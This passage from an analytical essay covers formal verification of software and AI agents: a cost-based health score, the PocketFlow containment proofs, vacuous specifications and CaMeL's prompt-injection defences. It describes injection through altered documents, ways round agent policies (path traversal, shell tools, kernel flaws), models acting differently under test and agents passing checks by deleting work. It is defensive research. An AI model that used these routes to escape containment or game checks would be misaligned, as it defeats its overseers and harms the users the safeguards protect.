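An engineer could also prove something about the score itself. *A Program Logic for First-Order Encapsulated WebAssembly* (Watt, Maksimović and colleagues, 2018) provides rules for proving what a module computes and uses them to verify a small library for storing sorted data. With such rules, an engineer could prove that A returns 10c + s, but not that B does. B would pass if the specification were c + s. The proof can therefore distinguish the two programs only because somebody has already put the 10 into the specification.

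### A health score that predicted cost

American health systems have used a real score with a fault much like B's. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. The score, a commercial product, helped choose patients for a care programme at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered whether to enrol those above the 55th.

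The team had records from 2013 to 2015 for 43,539 White patients and 6,079 Black patients. They compared the health of Black and White patients who had the same score. If the score measured need equally well for both groups, the two should have been about equally ill. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Measures of how severe the illnesses were, such as blood pressure and blood sugar, showed a similar pattern. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of patients who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

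The score did not use race as an input. Its makers trained it to predict each patient's health care costs, assuming that sicker people cost more. They do on average, but Black patients cost about $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The study attributes the difference partly to poorer access to care and partly to how doctors and the health system treat Black patients. At any given score, Black and White patients went on to have similar costs, so the score predicted costs well for both groups. A proof that the code computed the intended prediction would not have revealed the problem.

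To test whether the choice of target caused the bias, the team trained new models on the same data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It also worked with the researchers to try a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the bias by 84%, as measured by the excess illness of Black patients at a given score.

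This was a world-spec gap, and the manufacturer narrowed it by changing the specification. The number of recorded conditions is also a proxy, since a doctor has to see a patient before diagnosing anything. The measured disparity is therefore probably an underestimate, and a formula based on diagnoses would still miss part of what the hospital cares about.

### Fairness as a formula

A defender of formal methods could reply that the hospital should have added fairness to the specification. Researchers have written many fairness criteria as exact formulas, and nothing prevents an engineer from checking a score against one. Let G be a patient's group. One criterion, calibration, requires that people with the same score have the same expected outcome whichever group they belong to:

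E[outcome | score, G] = E[outcome | score].

The commercial score roughly satisfied this formula when the outcome was cost and violated it when the outcome was illness, so someone has to choose the outcome before using the formula to judge a score.

They also have to choose among criteria that conflict. Consider a rule that either refers a patient for extra care or doesn't, and suppose everyone agrees on who needs the care. Within a group, let p be the share of patients who need it. Let PPV be the share of referred patients who need it, FNR the share of patients in need whom the rule misses, and FPR the share of patients not in need whom it refers anyway. Each seems a reasonable thing to equalise between groups. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), Chouldechova points out that they are linked:

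FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a rule has a PPV of 80% and an FNR of 20% in each of two groups of 100 patients. In the first group, 50 patients need care. The rule refers 40 of them and 10 patients who don't need it, so its FPR is 10 out of 50, or 20%. In the second group, 20 patients need care. The rule refers 16 of them and 4 who don't need it, so its FPR is 4 out of 80, or 5%. Patients who don't need care are therefore four times as likely to get a place if they are in the first group. No adjustment to the rule can equalise all three rates while the groups differ in need, unless every patient it refers needs care.

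Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for numerical scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Their theorem doesn't show that fairness is meaningless or that a hospital may ignore it. A hospital could decide that missing a sick patient is worse than referring a healthy one, specify that only FNR must be equal, and check that it is. But the patients who do worse under that choice could reasonably object, and a theorem prover can't be used to resolve their objection.

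A fairness formula also differs from the four containment formulas in that it concerns a population as well as a program, and the program's code doesn't describe the population. An analyst can check the formula for last year's patients by counting. Extending the result to next year's patients requires assuming that they resemble last year's. This assumption is domain knowledge, the K in Zave and Jackson's formula, and it can stop being true if a clinic closes.

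### Distilling a network into code

Program A could come from a person or from a neural network. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2023) demonstrates the neural network route on a toy case, as part of a wider proposal by Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro. Tegmark and a colleague trained a small network to add binary numbers. An automatic process turned the network into Python code, and they then proved in the verification language Dafny that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data.

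*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a process works. The networks were recurrent, meaning they read an input one item at a time and update a list of numbers called the hidden state. The method first searches for the smallest network that learns the task perfectly and simplifies its weights. It then looks for structure in the hidden states. For binary addition, about 10,000 recorded states fell into four tight clusters, which represented two bits, the current output digit and the carry. Replacing each cluster with a pair of bits turns the network into a table of how each input changes the bits. Finally, the method searches for the shortest formula that reproduces the table.

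The method produced correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks on short lists of numbers. GPT-4 Turbo, working from example inputs and outputs, solved 30, and the method solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo had failed. The researchers excluded tasks that their networks did not learn perfectly, so the benchmark measures only how well the method extracts what a network has already learned. The results are now dated because recent language models write much longer programs directly. Nobody has shown that the method can extract everything a large language model has learned.

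In a more recent talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) suggests that the network could do the extracting. People would use powerful networks to discover new algorithms and write what they know as verified code, then deploy that code instead of the networks. He observes that cats can't write down any of what they know and people can write down a modest fraction, and he conjectures that the fraction grows with intelligence. He offers no measurements to support the conjecture, and it could fail for some kinds of knowledge, such as how to recognise a face.

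Binary addition is unusually suitable for this treatment because everyone agrees on what addition is. Tegmark could write down the right answer independently of the network and prove that the extracted code always gives it. A network trained on hospital records to predict cost would yield something like program B. The code would be short, readable and faithful to the network, but it would leave open the only question independent of the network, which is whether the hospital should rank patients that way. Distillation might still help, because a doctor who read c + s could object to the small weight on illness, which would be much harder to spot among a million network weights.

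### Progress in automated proof

Until recently, proofs took so much work that most engineers were discouraged from trying to verify anything. Kleppmann (2025) calculates in *Prediction* that seL4's proof took about half a person-day per line of code. Language models have quickly reduced this work, and they suit it because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof they write. Tegmark says a simple checker needs only about 300 lines of Python.

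He uses "vericoding" for the task in which a person writes a formal specification and an AI system produces both the code and a proof that the code meets it. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) assembled 12,504 specifications in three languages for *A benchmark for vericoding*. One is for a function that adds two bit strings. It requires the result to be a valid bit string whose value equals the sum of the inputs' values. Nine models together solved 82% of the tested tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean, counting a task as solved if any model solved it, usually within five attempts. The best single model scored 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9%.

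Scores have since risen sharply. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, selected 423 of the Lean tasks, leaving out several sources whose specifications came from automatic translation or scraped code. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of these tasks with reasoning off, under roughly the original procedure. When Yao turned reasoning on, let the model build on its earlier attempts and gave it a search tool for Lean's mathematical library, it solved 60.3% with ten calls per task and 95.0% with fifty. Much of the improvement therefore came from how people used the model.

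A comparison on VeriContest, a benchmark of programming-contest problems in Rust with expert-reviewed specifications, suggests the same conclusion. In the benchmark's original evaluation, which allowed one attempt per problem, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 92% of problems but an acceptable Verus proof for only 14%. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems from the benchmark's 1,007 problems, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 each. These are a company's figures for its own tool, and the conditions were easier in some respects, since the model worked in Lean and could submit each proof up to 40 times, although most proofs passed on the first submission.

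Larger programs are harder to prove correct. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests systems on whole software repositories, with modules that depend on one another. The best system tested, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, proved 87% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 of 43 repositories within 90 minutes. No system could complete ten of the repositories. Stronger models have appeared since, and the scoring program is much smaller than a typical contest problem, so proof is no longer a serious obstacle for programs of its size.

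### Choosing the specification

Specifying what a program should do remains just as hard when proofs become easier to produce. Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move to the specification, and asks how people will know that the properties they proved are the ones they cared about. He still counts this as progress, because writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand. He also thinks AI systems could help by translating between formal and natural language, though subtleties could be lost. *Intent Formalization* (2026) treats the problem as more serious, calling the gap between what users intend and what programs do "the bottleneck".

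Recent tests show that the translation often goes wrong. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote an acceptable specification from a plain description in only 48% of cases. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successful solutions to their own benchmark, in which models had proved what the specifications required. They found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of what their writers had meant.

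In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt another team's method for generating Python through Dafny, with Claude Opus 4.7. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the samples for a standard set of programming problems, but 94.7% of the accepted samples didn't state what the result should be. The verifier had confirmed other properties, such as termination. The researchers blame the way people report such results, since the original method never asked for a statement about the result. Their own system does require one, but between 11% and 15% of its verified Rust samples still failed hidden tests.

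In one of their examples, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result be non-negative. Given the list 5, 3, 7, the program returns 0, and the proof is valid. A person writing the program by hand would probably have made it return 7, because people tend to follow the purpose as well as the formula. An automated search for code and proof can produce any program that meets the formula, so a weak specification becomes riskier as people rely on the search and stop reading its output. Kleppmann looks forward to a time when engineers won't need to read the generated code.

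Proofs written by people also gave some protection that automated proofs may not, because the people writing them noticed faults in the specification, as the seL4 team did. Automated provers can find some of these faults. Ye and colleagues let their systems submit a proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy or contradicts another, and this exposed several errors in the benchmark. They acknowledge that this method cannot show whether a specification is correct or complete. The formulas 10c + s and c + s are both possible to satisfy, and neither contradicts itself, so such a proof could not rule out either one.

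Better models will probably write better specifications for contest problems, where experts agree on the answer and test cases can catch mistakes. *AuXSpec* (2026) is one attempt to train models for this, on the grounds that specification matters more as models improve at code and proof. The hospital, however, has no list of correct scores to test against. An AI system could usefully explain to the hospital what each formula would do to its patients, but somebody would still have to decide whether the programme exists to reduce illness or to save money, and patients, doctors and insurers might disagree.

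Proving that program A returns 10c + s and that program B returns c + s would cost $2.40 in total at the median price Serbanuta and colleagues report. Obermeyer and colleagues needed three years of records on nearly 50,000 people to discover that a formula based on cost was failing to select sick patients.

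## PocketFlow: a verified layer between an AI agent and its tools

The scoring program produced a number for people to act on, but an AI agent takes actions itself. A hospital could ask an agent to write to every patient who has missed an appointment, and it would open the list of appointments, look up addresses and send letters. A language model chooses each action, and engineers can't yet prove much about what it will choose.

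The model only produces text. A program called an agent framework, such as LangChain or the OpenAI Agents SDK, turns that text into actions. The framework sends the model a description of the task, reads the reply (a request to open a file, for example), carries out the request, and returns the result. The model then produces its next reply. If every action has to go through the framework, engineers can put rules there. Because the framework is conventional software, they can also try to prove that it enforces those rules.

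Moon and Varshney describe such a proof in *Containment Verification* (2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They compare their approach to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop by gravity when active control is lost, whatever the cause. Their test case is PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines of code. A programmer using PocketFlow defines a graph in which each node does one job, such as asking the model what to do next or reading a file. When a node finishes, it returns a label, and PocketFlow's dispatch loop follows the edge with that label to the next node. LangChain and similar frameworks have the same kind of loop but much more code around it.

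### Havoc

A proof about the framework has to assume something about the model that drives it. Moon and Varshney assume as little as they can. In their Dafny code, the model appears as a method with no body:

```
method {:extern} GetActionFromLLM(c: Constants, v: Variables)
    returns (action: Action)
    requires v.WF(c)
```

The last line requires only that the framework's state be well formed when it calls the model. The only restriction on the model's answer is its type, `Action`, which lists the four kinds of request that this version of PocketFlow accepts, so Dafny must allow for every value of that type at every step. Verification researchers call this "havoc". A proof that succeeds under havoc covers a model that picks actions at random, one that follows instructions an attacker has hidden in a document, and one that picks the most damaging sequence of actions.

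The seL4 proof similarly assumes that programs outside the kernel can make any change to memory they can access. Other researchers have also applied this idea to agents. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026), which covers the add-on scripts and instructions that agents load, treats the model as a "non-deterministic adversary" and calls this the strongest position available to a method that doesn't depend on the model's internals.

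Because the proof assumes nothing about the model, it can't cover any property that depends on the model behaving well. Moon and Varshney call the remaining properties boundary-enforceable. An engineer can state them in terms of the requested action, its arguments, the resulting event at the boundary and the state of the system, without interpreting what any text means. "The agent reads no file outside this folder" is boundary-enforceable, and "the agent's letters contain no false statements" is not. All boundary-enforceable properties are containment properties. They are also safety properties in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because any violation happens at a definite step. The framework enforces them much as Schneider's monitors would, but it refuses a bad request and continues, whereas his monitors halt the program.

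### The soundness theorem

Moon and Varshney describe the framework with a short abstract model of what it may do and a detailed operational model of how it works. In both, a step consists of the state beforehand, the action that the language model requests, the event that the framework emits, and the state afterwards. An event represents an effect on the outside world, such as reading a file, or no effect if the framework refuses the request.

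A step of the abstract model is (s, a, e, s′), and a step of the operational model is (t, a, f, t′). Each model has a policy, a formula that is true of acceptable steps. The abstract policy is P and the operational policy is Π. The symbol ~ relates corresponding states or events of the two models. The theorem has two proof obligations.

- Abstract safety: for every sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, …, every run of the abstract model satisfies P(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) at every step i.
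- Refinement: the starting states correspond, so s₀ ~ t₀. Whenever s ~ t and the operational model can take a step (t, a, f, t′), the abstract model can take a step (s, a, e, s′) with the same action such that s′ ~ t′ and e ~ f. For every pair of steps matched in this way, P(s, a, e, s′) ⇒ Π(t, a, f, t′).

If both hold, then however the actions are chosen, every run of the operational model satisfies

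Π(tᵢ, aᵢ, fᵢ, tᵢ₊₁) for every i.

As in seL4's refinement proof, matching single steps is enough to match runs of any length, so every run of the operational model has a corresponding abstract run with exactly the same actions. Abstract safety covers every sequence of actions, so P holds at each step of the abstract run, and therefore Π holds at each step of the operational run. The argument involves the language model only through the actions it requests.

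Unlike noninterference, Π concerns one step at a time, so refinement preserves it without the extra work on the specification that the seL4 team had to do.

The theorem is about events in a model, whereas the hospital cares about letters and files. Moon and Varshney connect the two by assuming that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the verified interface and appears in the model as an event. They call this assumption effect exclusivity. If it holds, every real effect satisfies Π. The Dafny proof does not establish it, so whoever deploys the agent has to ensure it, for example by running the framework in a sandbox that blocks every other route.

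### Allowed and refused requests

The policy that Moon and Varshney proved for PocketFlow has three rules. The agent may read files only under a chosen root folder. It may call only the tools on a fixed list, where a tool is a function that a programmer makes available to the agent, such as a web search. And it may take no more than a fixed number of steps. If T is the list of tools, k the number of steps taken so far and N the limit, the rules are:

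- read(p) ⇒ p starts with the root;
- call(t) ⇒ t ∈ T;
- k ≤ N.

Suppose the hospital sets the root to /ward/letters/, puts find_address and send_letter on the list, and allows four steps. For simplicity, suppose also that refused requests don't count towards the limit. The agent then makes seven requests.

| Request | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read /ward/letters/missed.txt | Allowed | The path is under the root |
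| Read /ward/payroll/pay.csv | Refused | The path is outside the root |
| Call find_address | Allowed | The tool is on the list |
| Call delete_record | Refused | The tool is not on the list |
| Call send_letter, "Your new appointment is on 3 May" | Allowed | The tool is on the list |
| Call send_letter, "Your operation is cancelled" | Allowed | The tool is on the list |
| Read /ward/letters/notes.txt | Refused | The agent has taken four steps |

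The proof guarantees each refusal, even if the model has worked out exactly how the framework works, but it guarantees nothing about the sixth request. The policy only checks that send_letter is on the list, so it allows the letter even if the operation is going ahead and the letter may keep the patient away from it.

The published theorem tests each file path with a predicate named StartsWith, which may not keep requests inside the permitted folder. On most systems, ".." in a path means "go up one folder", so /ward/letters/../payroll/pay.csv leads to the payroll file even though it starts with the permitted root, /ward/letters/. If paths are plain strings and nothing resolves the ".." before the check, the framework will allow this request. The proof will still be valid, and Dafny can't detect the problem, because the request satisfies the rule as written. An engineer who knows about the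 problem can fix it in a line or two.

### Specifications written by a language model

People wrote seL4's specifications and proofs over many years, whereas Moon and Varshney had language models write theirs. Their software processes a PocketFlow workflow's code in seven phases, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to explore the code and Claude Opus 4.7 to write the specification, the models and the proof. If Dafny rejects the result, the software can try again with a revised proof but must keep the same theorem.

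A model that can read the code might write a specification that only describes what the code already does. The proof would then succeed without showing that the code is safe. To prevent this, Moon and Varshney withheld the code from the step that writes the safety property. That step received only a description of the interface and a template of properties to fill in. Later steps had access to the code but could not weaken the property. Moon and Varshney express this separation as the claim that the property reveals no information about the code beyond what the interface description, the template and the model's weights already reveal. The condition about the weights matters because PocketFlow has been public since 2024 and Opus 4.7 may have learned some of its code in training.

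Each specification also had to pass three checks, which Moon and Varshney call gates, before the final proof attempt.

- Resolution: Dafny must be able to parse the specification and check its types within 30 seconds.
- Vacuity: Dafny must reject a version of the proof with the lemmas emptied and the main invariant cut down to almost nothing. If it accepted that version, the specification would demand nothing of the framework.
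- Discrimination: Dafny must reject a version into which a language model has inserted a plausible mistake.

Moon and Varshney tried this on two workflows: an agent that reads files and an agent that retrieves documents to help answer questions. Across four runs, some with the code withheld and some with it available, every path through the workflows passed all three gates. Dafny completed every proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Runs with the code available used 25–56% more tokens because the step that writes the property had the whole codebase to read.

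### The empty rule

Withholding the code made little difference to the specification for the file-reading agent, but for the document-retrieving agent it determined whether one of the rules had any effect.

This agent keeps a list of the documents it has read, docs_read, and should add only documents that appear in allowed_docs. The template had no place for either list. It did have tool_calls and allowed_tools, along with the rule

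for every i, tool_calls[i] ∈ allowed_tools.

When the language model could not read the code, it used the template and recorded each document as a tool call. The names were wrong, but the resulting rule required every document to be on the approved list, as intended. When the model could read the code, it distinguished documents from tool calls and left tool_calls empty. This made the rule vacuously true whatever the agent read, because an empty list has no members that could break it.

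Both specifications passed all three gates. The gates test whether the main body of the proof requires anything, but they don't test each rule separately, so they could not catch a rule that never applied. Moon and Varshney propose an extra check that every rule applies to something in at least one state the system can reach. They found the fault in one of only two workflows, too few to estimate how often it occurs.

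Vacuous checks also occur in agent software that nobody has tried to prove correct. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, trace the term to work on model checking from 2001 and define a vacuous check as one that passes when what it should examine is missing. An agent can satisfy such a check by deleting its work. They searched their own catalogue of agent tasks and found 47 of these checks in code that had shipped and passed review. One was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It built its search pattern from a list of genuine citations, so when an agent cited an invented case in an unknown series of law reports, the check never found the citation.

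After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired the checks, the checks accepted none of 209 deliberately ruined pieces of work. They then froze the checks and ruined the work in new ways, and the checks accepted 23.3% of it. The perfect score had come from tuning the checks to one set of faults. The same could happen to Moon and Varshney's discrimination gate, which tests a specification against a mistake that a language model picked as plausible.

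### Three sources of failure

Moon and Varshney list three ways in which a deployed system could still break the hospital's intended policy.

Dafny rejects the refinement proof if the framework as modelled can do something the specification forbids. This is the spec-implementation gap, the only one of the three that a proof can detect.

An effect might also bypass the interface if the agent's code calls Python directly or reaches the network through a connection that nobody closed. Bugs in the Python runtime, the operating system or the hardware could also let an effect bypass it, and seL4 similarly relies on assumptions about its hardware. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that lets a program gain privileges it shouldn't have. It had been in Linux for nearly a decade when researchers disclosed it in April 2026. The trusted base also includes Dafny, its compiler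 and the code that turns the language model's text into a value of type `Action`.

Finally, the policy might not capture what people wanted. The empty rule, the path containing ".." and the false letter about the operation are examples. This is the world-spec gap, and neither Dafny nor a better prover could find it from the code.

The proof applies to a dispatch loop written in Dafny, which the Dafny compiler turns into Python. The ordinary version of PocketFlow uses different code that has no proof. Even for the compiled version, the theorem concerns the operational model, which leaves out timing, side channels and programs that run at the same time. Moon and Varshney tested the compiled Python on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only the permitted ones.

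### More capable models

Moon and Varshney claim that the guarantee doesn't weaken as AI systems improve. Moon writes in the abstract of a talk, *Containment Verification* (Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars), that the proof applies whether the system is "narrow, general, superintelligent, aligned, misaligned, or adversarial".

The theorem would hold even for a superintelligent model, which would still have to choose among the same four kinds of request, all covered by the proof. The hospital could replace its model every month without proving anything again. Test results might not apply to a new model, because it might behave differently. Even the old model might behave differently outside tests if it can tell when somebody is testing it.

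It is less clearly true of the deployed system, because effect exclusivity might fail. Moon and Varshney reply that the match between specification and running code is a property of ordinary software and doesn't get worse when the model gets better. The number of holes may well stay the same, but a better model is more likely to find one. Copy Fail would have been harmless to a hospital whose agent could only write letters and didn't know how to attack a kernel. A model that is good at finding software flaws might discover the next one before people do. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend a sandbox around the framework, which makes an escape harder but has its own trusted base.

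The paper also ranks safety methods by the range of situations each one covers. Testing a model gives "empirical" evidence about the cases tested, training methods give at best a "distributional" guarantee about typical inputs, and only containment verification gives a "universal" guarantee. The ranking favours containment verification partly because it ignores which harms each method addresses. A universal guarantee about file paths cannot replace weaker evidence that a model's statements are truthful. The ranking also puts sandboxes at the empirical level, which is fair for common products such as Docker but not for seL4 or Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine, which have proofs of their own.

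### The width of the interface

The theorem's protection depends on what the interface allows. Suppose the hospital adds a shell, which runs any command it receives, to the list of allowed tools. The agent can then call the shell with a command that prints the payroll file. The framework checks that the shell is on the list and allows the call. It never applies the rule about file reads, because the event is a tool call. The policy holds at every step, yet the agent can do anything the shell's own permissions allow.

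Moon and Varshney acknowledge this, writing that a general shell "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive". They conclude that an agent's safety depends largely on how narrow an interface its designers choose, and they consider it an advantage that others can inspect and dispute that choice. But a narrower interface also makes an agent less useful. Many programming agents need a shell, so the guarantee is weakest for some of the most capable agents.

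Designers can sometimes narrow a tool instead of removing it. The hospital could replace send_letter with a tool that takes only a patient's number, copies the date of the appointment from the booking system and prints a standard letter. The agent could no longer send a letter cancelling an operation, because the tool can't write one. Jackson called this kind of change environment engineering, and it lets a containment rule exclude one harm to patients. The agent also couldn't answer a patient's question about parking or explain what to bring.

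When the interface has to carry free text, a more capable model can do more harm through it without breaking a rule. The patient might ring the ward about a clumsy false letter but not about a convincing one. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their guarantee, because judging them requires interpreting the text, and leave them to methods that work on the model itself. They reply that the gravest dangers, such as stealing a model's weights or disabling the software that monitors it, require actions at the boundary. Whether most catastrophes would have to cross such a boundary is a separate question.

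Privacy is an intermediate case. The agent may read one patient's notes under the root folder and may send a letter to another patient, so the three rules allow it to put the notes in the letter. To prevent this, the framework would have to track where data came from, as a system called CaMeL does.

### Towards larger frameworks

PocketFlow is a small demonstration, with four kinds of action, three rules and two workflows. Moon and Varshney name LangChain as the natural next target and say the real test is whether their method can handle interfaces with dozens of kinds of action. They believe theirs is the first deductive verification of an agent framework. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) contains a similar claim about a new programming language for agents, whose interpreter has proofs in Lean. Which of the two was first depends on whether a new language counts as a framework. *Toward Safe LLM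 Agents* (2026), a survey, ranks theorem proving as the method with the highest assurance but finds it limited so far to agents that work through code.

Later projects have mostly built new verified components instead of proving properties of a large existing framework. *Lean4Agent* (2026) offers a Lean library whose most basic layer checks the structure of a workflow, such as whether the agent can reach every node. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) goes further towards practical use. Its verified core, also in Lean, checks each tool call before the tool runs, and its rules can limit how many times an agent does something.

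Such limits are easy to get wrong. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues describe an agent with one permission to delete file B once and another to delete file A once. The system searches the permissions in that order. An administrator then widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission and has only the permission for A left. It can then delete A a second time, which was forbidden, but can't delete B as intended, even though the change seemed only to give it more freedom.

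The team wrote 51 policy changes to test a method for certifying that a change leaves every legitimate workflow intact. The method certified all 21 that did and none of the 30 that didn't. A certified change can still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on letters from one to two leaves every workflow intact but lets the agent send a second letter. The team also checks for useful workflows as well as forbidden ones, because a policy that refuses everything is safe but useless. Agenra still depends on PocketFlow's assumptions that every relevant effect passes through the modelled interface and that tools do only what is in their declarations. The core can enforce only the rules that someone put in the policy.

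*Tether* (2026), by Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, mainly at Google DeepMind, describes a system that checks shell commands by what they do. The system runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, holds back its network requests, and records its calls to the operating system. It lets the effects through only if the policy allows them. If the hospital's agent used a shell to print the payroll file, such a system could detect the read itself, whatever the command was called. This enlarges the trusted base, which now includes the operating-system kernel, the recording software and the code that works out from the recordings what the command did.

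In tests on programming agents, PocketFlow blocked every attack within its scope. Sistla and colleagues exclude "purely semantic attacks" from that scope, which are attacks that break no rule about files, networks or data flow. They say no formal guardrail can stop these without making the agent less useful. An example would be using an approved tool to send the right patient a letter that falsely cancels their operation.

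## CaMeL: proving where data may flow in an AI assistant

To keep one patient's notes out of another patient's letter, PocketFlow would have to track where each piece of text came from. Researchers have used this kind of tracking against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material an assistant will read, such as an email or a web page. A language model receives its user's request and the material it reads as one stream of text. Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that nobody has a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one kind of text while safely applying them to another. An assistant that summarises a doctor's email might therefore obey instructions that a stranger put in one of the messages.

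### Two models and an interpreter

Willison (2023) proposed a partial remedy in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, which splits the assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model never receives the quarantined model's output, only a placeholder name for it.

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out a weakness in this design. The privileged model may correctly decide to email a document to Bob, but the quarantined model still has to find Bob's address in the untrusted text. Anyone who can tamper with that text can supply a different address. The paper's system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds an interpreter, a conventional program that runs between the models and the tools. CaMeL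 works in four steps.

1. The privileged model writes a program in a restricted version of Python. It works from the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and sees no other data.
2. The interpreter runs the program. When a line needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which returns a value of a fixed type, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter labels every value with its sources (where it came from) and its readers (who may see it). A value computed from other values carries their history with it.
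4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that receives the tool's name, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny".

Debenedetti and colleagues call the labels capabilities. In seL4 a capability gives a program access to something, whereas in CaMeL it describes a piece of data.

### One request, label by label

In Debenedetti and colleagues' example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. A simplified version of the privileged model's program might be:

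```
notes    = read_meeting_notes()
name     = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose that the user, Bob and Carol may read the notes, but only the user and Bob may read the document. The interpreter would then attach these labels:

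| Value | Sources | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| notes | Notes file | User, Bob, Carol |
| name | Notes file, quarantined model | User, Bob, Carol |
| address | Notes file, quarantined model | User, Bob, Carol |
| document | Notes file, quarantined model, document store | User, Bob |

Suppose also that the policy always allows the assistant to read notes and fetch documents, but allows an email only if the recipient is one of the attached document's readers. If the notes are genuine, the quarantined model returns Bob's address, and the interpreter sends the email because Bob is one of the document's readers. If somebody has altered the notes, the quarantined model may return a stranger's address. The program still has the same five lines, because the privileged model wrote it without seeing the notes. But the stranger is not one of the document's readers, so the interpreter refuses to send the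 email.

Willison describes a stricter policy, under which the assistant must ask the user before emailing any address the user doesn't already trust. The user would then have to confirm even Bob's genuine address if it was new. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that people who have to approve many harmless actions tend to start approving everything, and that somebody has to write and maintain the policies.

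The policy about readers does not stop every attack. If the altered notes name a different document that Bob may also read, the interpreter will send him the wrong one. This leaks no secret, but Bob may act on outdated information, such as last year's treatment guidelines.

### Limits on actions and data

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, give a definition of what CaMeL guarantees. Its main part is control-flow integrity, which means that the assistant's tool calls follow a plan determined only by trusted information. Let u be the user's request, d all the untrusted data the assistant reads, and plan(u) the program that the privileged model writes. Let calls(u, d) be the sequence of tools used in a run, and paths(plan(u)) the set of sequences that the program could produce. The property requires that, for every d,

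calls(u, d) ∈ paths(plan(u)).

Untrusted text can affect which branch of an "if" the program takes, but it can't add a branch. The definition also requires the interpreter to apply the policy to every tool call. Both requirements are containment properties, since they concern tools, arguments and labels. They hold whatever the quarantined model returns, much as Moon and Varshney's theorem holds whatever action a model requests. Neither requirement protects the user if the privileged model misunderstands an honest request and writes a bad program.

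CaMeL has no machine-checked proof of the kind that seL4 and PocketFlow have. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, note that the original paper listed this lack of formality as a limitation. The case for the guarantee is an argument about how the interpreter works, and *The LLMbda Calculus* identifies a gap in it. The interpreter can miss information that a program reveals by *not* taking a branch. A textbook example uses a secret that is either true or false:

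```
probe = True
copy  = True
if secret:
    probe = False
if probe:
    copy = False
```

If the secret is true, `probe` becomes false and gets the secret's label. The program then skips the last line, so `copy` stays true. If the secret is false, the program skips the first branch, so `probe` stays true with no label, and the last line sets `copy` to false. Either way, `copy` equals the secret but has no label, so a policy that checks labels would let anyone read it.

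Like Schneider's monitors, the interpreter checks only one run, so it misses a leak that a proof of noninterference would expose. The paper describes a single leaked bit as unremarkable, since most such systems tolerate about that much. An outsider would also struggle to exploit such a leak, because only the privileged model writes the program, and it never receives the outsider's text. The leak matters more if the program accidentally repeats it in a loop.

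A larger limitation is that CaMeL doesn't prevent planted text from misleading the user. Suppose a doctor asks for a summary of meeting notes, and someone has planted text in them that makes the quarantined model write that the committee approved a drug the committee had in fact rejected. The program reads the notes, summarises them and displays the result as planned. The policy allows the display because the doctor is allowed to read the notes. If the doctor then prescribes the drug, the patient may be harmed even though the assistant followed all its rules.

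### Requests between agents

CaMeL is designed for a single assistant with a single user. Many newer systems have a coordinating agent that delegates work to others, such as one that searches a database and another that sends messages. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that such a system can break control-flow integrity even if every agent in it runs CaMeL, because each agent treats the agent that called it as its user. If the coordinator includes text from the database in its request to the messaging agent, the messaging agent's privileged model treats that text as trusted instructions.

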